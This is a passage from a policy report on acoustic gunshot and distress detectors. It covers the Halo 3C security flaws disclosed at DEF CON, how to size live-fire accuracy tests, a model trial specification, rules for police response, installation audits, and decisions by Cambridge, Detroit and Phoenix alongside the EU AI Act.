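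This change would remove the safeguard SoundThinking puts first, which is that voices never trigger the system. A scream is a voice, so a distress detector has to react to voices, and any clip it saves will contain one by design. A scream is also much quieter than a gunshot and would seldom reach three widely spaced sensors. The system would probably have to rely on one microphone or place microphones closer together, and either would bring more speech within its range.

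The argument for the feature is good, because somebody attacked without a gun may be unable to phone for help. But its false alarms would also intrude on privacy. The aggression detector that ProPublica tested triggered 565 times during two hours of students' games, and a device that saved a clip each time would have stored that many clips of teenagers playing.

EFF sees the use of recorded voices in court as an earlier example of a gunshot detector being used for a second purpose. The comparison is only partly fair, since the sensors in Oakland and New Bedford picked up those voices by accident while detecting gunfire. Records can also be put to new uses without any change to the microphones. The Policing Project found that ShotSpotter's operator shared data with hospitals, researchers and other parties it said it could not name under its contracts. The shared data did not include audio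 clips at the time.

### A school sensor that could become a bug

Privacy policies don't stop someone from hacking a listening device. The Halo 3C looks like a smoke detector and detects smoke and vaping, mainly in schools. It also has a microphone that listens for aggression, gunshots and keywords such as a call for help, according to 404 Media's *It Looks Like a School Vape Detector*. Its maker, IPVideo Corporation, belongs to Motorola. Reynaldo Vasquez-Garcia first noticed the devices at 16, while looking at what was connected to his high school's Wi-Fi. *Unmasking the Snitch Puck* (2025), the summary of a talk at the hacker conference DEF CON, reports that he examined one a couple of years later, after it appeared on eBay.

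He and a fellow researcher called Nyx presented their findings in August 2025. They had found security flaws that let anyone on the same network take full control of a Halo 3C, according to an article quoted by Spybusters (2025), a security blog. An intruder could have

- listened to the room in real time
- switched off the detection features
- sent fake alerts for vaping or gunshots
- played any sound through the device's speaker.

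Most of the defences described so far would not stop the fake alerts. An intruder who can send a gunshot alert directly does not need to trigger the classifier with a firecracker or an adversarial example, so a more accurate classifier would not help. If the school passed the alert on to the police, officers could arrive expecting a gunman.

The attacker had to be on the same network, which rules out most strangers but may exclude very few pupils in a school. Vasquez-Garcia had found the devices from an ordinary laptop. Notebookcheck reports that housing developments and other public buildings also use the devices, and a listening device in a home could reveal far more than a microphone on a lamp post.

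Motorola said it had developed an update to fix the flaws, and cloud-connected devices would receive it automatically by the end of that week. This was a quick response, but devices without a cloud connection would have to be updated by hand, and a school that doesn't know it has them is unlikely to do that. The update also leaves the microphone in place, so another flaw could expose the room again.

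## What responsible deployment requires

Before choosing a supplier, a city or other operator needs to decide how people will respond to alerts. It might send armed officers to the location immediately, or add the location to a list of places to search for shell casings in the morning. A false alarm does far more harm in the first case, so nobody can set a sensible alert threshold or judge a test result until the operator has chosen the response.

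The decision should fit into one or two sentences that name who acts, how soon, and what they may do on arrival. A care home might decide that staff will reach the bedroom within five minutes of an alert and keep up their hourly rounds. A manager can test whether a city's decision is clear by showing the same sample alert to several dispatchers separately and checking that they all say they would do the same thing.

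### How many test gunshots are enough

Recall, the share of real gunshots a system detects, can't be measured from everyday alerts, because nobody knows how many shots the system missed. Testers therefore have to fire guns into a bullet trap, as Pittsburgh's police did. They have to repeat the test in each city, because echo, noise and sensor spacing vary.

A small demonstration proves little. If a system detects 18 of 20 shots, its measured recall is 90%, but its true recall could plausibly be as low as 72%. To support a claim of at least 90%, testers work out how often a system with a recall of exactly 90% would do equally well by luck. With *n* test shots, the chance that it misses no more than *c* of them is

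$$P = \sum_{k=0}^{c}\binom{n}{k}\,0.1^{k}\,0.9^{\,n-k}$$

The sum adds the chances of no misses, one miss and so on up to *c* misses. Testers usually want *P* to be at most 5%. If they allow no misses, the formula becomes 0.9ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at 29 shots.

| Test gunshots | Misses allowed | Chance of passing if true recall is 90% | Chance of passing if true recall is 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
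| 29 | 0 | 4.7% | 23% |
| 103 | 5 | 4.8% | 59% |
| 200 | 12 | 3.2% | 80% |

Detecting 29 shots in a row is enough to support the claim, but a test that short would fail most systems that should pass. With 200 shots, a system that catches 95% of gunfire has a four in five chance of passing.

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent, and shots from the same car park are not. If a building blocks one shot there, it will probably block the next. With *m* tests at each place and a similarity ρ between 0 and 1, *n* tests are worth only

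$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Pittsburgh's officers ran 162 tests at nine places, 18 at each. If the correlation between results at the same place (ρ) were 0.3, a value chosen only for illustration, those tests would provide about as much information as 27 independent ones. A city learns much more by firing once at each of 200 places.

### Limits on both kinds of error

New York's contract formula penalises missed shots but not false alarms, so a city should write limits for both into the contract before testing starts. Testers can measure false alarms with firecrackers, nail guns and other everyday sounds that resemble gunfire. If no more than 4 of 200 such sounds trigger an alert, the city can be 95% confident that the system mistakes fewer than 5% of these sounds for gunfire.

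That test can't predict precision, which depends on how common gunfire is in the area. Only a period of normal use can show how many alerts lead to evidence, and the city has to decide how to count the unconfirmed ones. Tuccille's *Roanoke Removes Gunshot Detectors Months After Approving Them* quotes a report by Jonathan Hofer of the Independent Institute, a think tank, which puts false positive rates above 80% in major cities. Rates that high are hard to reach without counting unconfirmed alerts as false, whereas ShotSpotter counts them as correct in its 97% figure.

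A city can avoid both assumptions by measuring the officer time spent on unconfirmed alerts instead of counting them as errors. Officers spend the same time on an unconfirmed alert whether or not anyone fired a gun. In June 2023, New York's police made about 6.7 responses to unconfirmed alerts for every response to a confirmed shooting, and a council can decide what ratio it is willing to pay for.

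A search drill would also help interpret the unconfirmed alerts. Testers leave casings at some sites, and officers who know it is an exercise look for them. If officers find casings at 80% of the drill sites and after 20% of the system's alerts, casings were probably present at about 25% of the alert locations. At least a quarter of the alerts were then for actual gunfire, unless some casings came from earlier shootings.

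### A trial on one page

The following specification is an example for a mid-sized city. The limits on responses and the dates are choices that a council could change.

| Item | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether alerts should send patrol cars to outdoor gunfire in a named area |
| Tester | An organisation independent of the supplier and the police |
| Known gunshots | 200 places drawn at random, one test at each, with common types of gun, by day and night |
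| Other bangs | 200, one at each of the same places |
| Secrecy | The supplier knows the month but not the days or times |
| Pass mark for gunshots | At most 12 misses; a location more than 25 metres out counts as a miss |
| Pass mark for other bangs | At most 4 alerts |
| Normal use | 90 days of police responses under a written response rule |
| Unconfirmed alerts | Reported separately, and never as correct or false |
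| Limit on responses | At most four without a confirmed shooting for each one with |
| Stopping rule | Fail at the 13th miss or the 5th alert for another bang; no early pass; suspend responses if officers injure someone, until an outside review |
| End | Sensors off on day 120 unless the council votes to keep them after reading the results |

The stopping rule saves effort on bad systems. One that catches half of all gunfire, as ShotSpotter did with serious incidents in Durham, would fail after about 26 shots. But testers must not stop early for a good result, because declaring success whenever the count looked favourable would give a system with a recall of 90% many chances to pass by luck instead of one.

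The city needs to warn residents and dispatchers about the tests so that nobody panics and no patrol car responds. It can tell residents the month and give the exact times only to the dispatch centre, so that reviewers judge the test sounds as they would any others.

The pass mark applies to the whole area. If 50 of the shots fall in one neighbourhood, they support a recall of 90% there only if the system misses at most one. A city with a district like Manhattan, where the score was much lower than in other boroughs, should test that district separately.

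### A response that fits the evidence

Some alerts deserve a faster response than others. Denver's police respond only if an alert is for at least three shots, matches a 911 call or comes from a known hotspot, according to Denver7. Evidence from Fayetteville supports the first two conditions. Police there found casings more often when an alert came with a call. When nobody called, they found casings more often after alerts for several shots than after alerts for one.

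The hotspot condition is weaker because Denver has concentrated its sensors in areas with a history of gun violence, so this condition alone may let most alerts through. The police also told the city council that the data used to place the sensors is now five to ten years old. A list of hotspots needs regular updates from confirmed shootings, or officers will keep responding based on where shootings happened years ago.

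Denver's rule also means that no officer responds to a single shot fired outside a hotspot if nobody calls, even if the bullet hit someone. Police could reduce this risk by sending one car at normal speed or by searching for casings the next morning. An auditor can check whether officers follow any such rule by comparing their responses to a random sample of alerts with what the rule requires.

The message sent to officers should also match the evidence. It should state when an alert is unconfirmed and that the alert does not describe a suspect, because officers in Chicago sometimes treated the frequency of alerts alone as a reason for suspicion.

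### Attacks and installation

No available defence stops someone from triggering a false alert with a blank-firing pistol, so attack testing has to include the people who respond as well as the classifier. Testers should play recordings of gunfire, try to hide real test shots under noise, try to break into the sensors over the network, and send twenty false alerts within a few minutes to see how dispatchers cope. The operator passes if it can produce a record of every attempt, a repair or a plan for each attack that worked, and a repeat test of the repairs.

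Clerical mistakes can do as much damage as an attacker. Roanoke, Virginia, approved 75 of Flock Safety's Raven gunshot detectors in April 2026. By the time the city ended the programme a few months later, crews had installed 41 of them, 30 in the wrong place. Tuccille, an opinion writer critical of the technology, quotes The Roanoke Star's explanation that somebody had mistyped addresses, including "Orange Ave." as "Grange Ave." more than once, and that the crews worked from a list the council had never approved. The city first reported 16 misplaced sensors and corrected the figure to 30 a day later.

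A misplaced microphone picks up people whom the council never agreed to monitor and leaves a gap in coverage elsewhere. It may also cause the system to locate sounds incorrectly. If the software relies on a typed address 100 metres from the real sensor, the expected arrival time of a bang can be wrong by up to 0.29 seconds, enough to place a gunshot on another street.

Someone other than the installer should therefore visit every sensor, photograph it, check its GPS position against the approved list and play a test sound. Two people could probably do this for 41 sensors in a few days. The operator should play the test sound again whenever it replaces a microphone or the supplier updates the software.

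### Records that outsiders can check

For each alert, a log should record the classifier's score, the reviewer's label and any later changes to that label, the time of each step, what officers found and did, and what detectives learned afterwards. Without these records, nobody can settle the disputes about New York's unconfirmed alerts or Detroit's arrest totals. Divya Ramjee, who studied Detroit's system, said in Michigan Public's *Detroit takes aim at ShotSpotter* (2026) that data on ambulance response times and victims' outcomes would have allowed firmer conclusions.

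An outside auditor should be able to recalculate every published figure from the log. The public version of the log can leave out names and exact addresses, but it should include months with poor results and failed tests.

People affected by an alert also need a way to contest it. Someone police search after a false alarm may never learn that the officers were responding to a microphone alert, so officers could give them a card with the alert number and the address for complaints. The operator must preserve the audio as soon as police stop, arrest or injure anyone, before the sensors overwrite it.

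An auditor can test the procedure by filing a mock appeal and checking whether the recording, the log entry and a decision arrive in time. As with New York's noise summonses, a low number of successful appeals does not prove accuracy.

### A date on which the system stops

Systems tend to keep running unless somebody shuts them down. Bianchi and Lennon (2026) report in *ShotSpotter may not shut down in New Bedford after all* that ShotSpotter was still active in New Bedford, Massachusetts, in August 2026 although its contract had expired, and that the city was in new talks with the company. An end date works only if the sensors shut off on that day without another vote. The simplest check is whether the last alert came before that date.

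The city should also plan for when it stops using the system. Denver's contract ends in December, and its police had no replacement supplier when Denver7 reported on the phase-out. The police are encouraging residents to call 911 when they hear gunfire, which is sensible because people may have got out of the habit.

### Three councils and their evidence

In 2026, councils in Cambridge (Massachusetts), Detroit and Phoenix all had to decide whether to keep a gunshot detection system.

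| | Cambridge | Detroit | Phoenix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Ended the contract in May; reactivated the system for 90 days in August | Extended the contract in June for nine months | Renewed in December for five years |
| Vote | 5 to 2, with two voting "present"; then 6 to 3 | 5 to 4 | 8 to 1 |
| Main evidence in favour | 11 detections of gunfire that nobody had called in | Arrest counts, individual rescues and fewer gunshot alerts | Response times of 12 minutes instead of 18 |
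| Main weakness | No matching count of fruitless alerts | A study found no measurable effect on response times | An internal evaluation and one limited study from 2021 |

Cambridge's council reversed its decision on a gunshot locating system without new measurements. In May, Fox News reports, the city manager and the acting police commissioner wanted to keep the system, while critics called it unreliable and worried about the company's alleged links to immigration enforcement. In July, someone shot and killed Xavier Bautista, a city worker, and pedestrians found his body. The council then voted to bring the system back (Crochiere, 2026, *Mass. council votes to reactivate gunshot locating system after fatal shooting*). One death is a strong reason to reconsider the system, but it can't show how often the sensors would detect a shooting or how often they would be wrong.

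The council also set up an assembly of residents. The city invited 15,000 households and drew 40 people by lottery from more than 400 applicants, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Cambridge Selects 40 Residents for Surveillance Tech Assembly Through Lottery* (2026). The members have heard from activists, researchers, officials and relatives of people affected by gun violence. The City of Cambridge's *Cambridge Civic Assembly to Finalize Recommendations for City Council in Last Session* (2026) announces a vote on draft recommendations at the final session in December. An assembly can judge how much error residents will accept, but someone still has to measure the errors.

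Detroit's council asked for more data before it voted on extending the city's ShotSpotter contract. CBS News' *Detroit City Council delays decision on ShotSpotter contract extension* reports that police pointed to a fall of about 40% in gunshot alerts in the covered areas. Fewer alerts could mean less gunfire, but alerts would also fall if the system missed more shots. Council member Gabriela Santiago-Romero asked whether crime would keep falling if the city removed ShotSpotter and kept funding violence prevention, which the police figures could not show.

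Detroit's ShotSpotter extension, which costs almost $2.1 million, gives police nine months to test rival systems, according to CBS News' *Detroit City Council OKs $2M ShotSpotter extension*. Three companies have bid, including SoundThinking and Motorola Solutions. Nine months is enough time to put all three companies' systems through the same live-fire test.

Phoenix made the longest commitment on thin evidence. Its police own 291 FireFLY sensors, and the city will pay for a subscription to keep using them. The 2021 Arizona State University study gave the system "preliminary support" and called for a more rigorous evaluation. A police commander told Buchanan that too many other things had changed to credit FireFLY with the fall in crime. The shorter response times may be real, but the new real-time crime centres could also have contributed to them, because they opened when the police added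 most of the sensors.

The evidence reported from these debates included no local test with known gunshots in any of the three cities. Chicago could also end up without such a test. *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement* (Lum, 2026) reports that the city's chief procurement officer has until 18 December to award a contract or explain the delay to the council. A city facing such a deadline can still make the test a condition of the contract and withhold most of the payment until the system passes.

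### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product or because its use is listed in Annex III. According to the European Commission's examples, the law-enforcement part of Annex III does not cover gunshot detectors because they detect sounds, not people. The examples also exclude number plate readers and systems that check whether drivers break road safety rules, so the law-enforcement part may not cover noise cameras either.

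Gunshot alerts could still be high-risk because Annex III also covers AI used "to dispatch, or to establish priority in the dispatching of" emergency services, including the police, as quoted in EENA's *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services*. Software that turns an alert into a top-priority job for the nearest patrol car might qualify, but a detector that only marks the location on a map probably would not.

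A supplier could not avoid the high-risk classification by splitting the software or adding a human reviewer. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treats linked systems as one if their joint output materially influences an individual decision, and human involvement does not by itself change the class. A supplier can claim an exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks, but would have difficulty arguing that sending armed police is preparatory. The guidelines also list emotion recognition as a separate high-risk use, which could matter for school devices that try to detect anger in voices. They are still a draft, published for consultation in May.

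Home devices will more often fall outside the law. A July amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), limits the term "safety component" to systems whose provider intends them to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, and excludes those meant only for convenience or user assistance. A maker that sells smoke alarm recognition as a convenience and warns customers not to rely on it may therefore avoid the law's duties, even if customers do rely on it.

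The same amendment delayed the rules. High-risk duties for uses on the Annex III list now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for safety components of regulated products start on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The stated reasons are late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. A city that buys a system this winter could therefore use it for roughly nine months to a year before the Annex III duties start.

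### Data protection and local ordinances

European data protection law already requires an organisation to write a data protection impact assessment before it uses personal data in a way that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The assessment describes the system, explains why it is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks and the measures against them. The General Data Protection Regulation specifically requires one for large-scale, systematic monitoring of public places, and a parallel directive puts a similar duty on police. If the risk remains high despite the planned measures, the organisation must consult the data protection authority before it starts.

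The duty depends on whether the system handles personal data, which in Orléans depended on the link between the detectors and the cameras. An operator should therefore assess the whole system, including any linked cameras, and repeat the assessment whenever it adds a camera or a new class of sound. It should examine necessity most carefully, because Orléans lost in court on that point.

Some U.S. cities have written their own rules. In Alexandria, Virginia, police must submit an impact report at least 45 days before a public hearing on a new surveillance technology, according to FOX 5 DC's *Alexandria leaders moves forward with new rules for oversight*. The report must cover how the technology works, why police need it, its safeguards and cost, and whether it uses AI. Approval lasts up to five years, with annual reports on use. Quincy, Massachusetts, will require a public hearing before the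 city signs with a new surveillance company, after the council overrode the mayor's veto, according to Boston 25 News's *Quincy City Council overrides mayor’s veto to increase surveillance camera oversight* (2026).

Both cities acted after disputes about number plate cameras, but their rules for surveillance technology could also cover microphones. As reported, neither set of rules requires a measured error rate. A police department could submit a complete impact report that repeats the supplier's 97% figure and leaves the council no better informed about accuracy. A council can avoid this by asking for the trial results in the impact report.

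### The objection from cost and delay

Critics of such demands argue that they cost too much and keep a useful tool from people who need it now. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues more generally that the AI Act requires too much of high-risk systems, and that the July amendment gave more time without fixing that. In Cambridge, councillor Timothy Flaherty said that people who thought the costs of ShotSpotter outweighed its benefits were ignoring real-life consequences.

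The concern about delaying help to gunshot victims is serious. In Chicago, officers aided eight victims in nine months after alerts that came without a 911 call. If a city of that size switched its system off for a three-month study, two or three such people might wait longer for help, so the specification above keeps police responding during the trial. Hofer recommends that cities hold off until independent tests show that the technology works, but somebody has to host those tests, and a trial with an end date is a reasonable way to do it.

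The live-fire test would cost little relative to a large contract. Ten sessions, each covering 20 places and requiring six people for six hours, would take 360 staff hours. New York's officers spent more than that, about 427 hours, in a single month on alerts with no confirmed shooting. At an assumed $100 an hour, the staff time would cost $36,000. Even if independent engineers, street closures and analysis added five times that amount, the total of $216,000 would be 3.5% of what Phoenix may spend on its renewal.

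The objection that testing costs too much is much stronger for a small city. Roanoke's programme ran on a federal grant of $54,675, and the full test would have cost about four times that. Small cities could share one large test of a supplier's classifier and reviewers, and each pay only for installation checks and a few dozen local test shots. The shared test would not capture every local echo, so these cities should claim less for the result and send officers more cautiously. Roanoke could have prevented its failure without live fire if someone had compared the addresses with the approved list.

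Requirements should also be lighter when the stakes are lower. A smart speaker that notifies its owner of breaking glass does not need a public hearing or live-fire tests with a bullet trap, though a published miss rate would help buyers.
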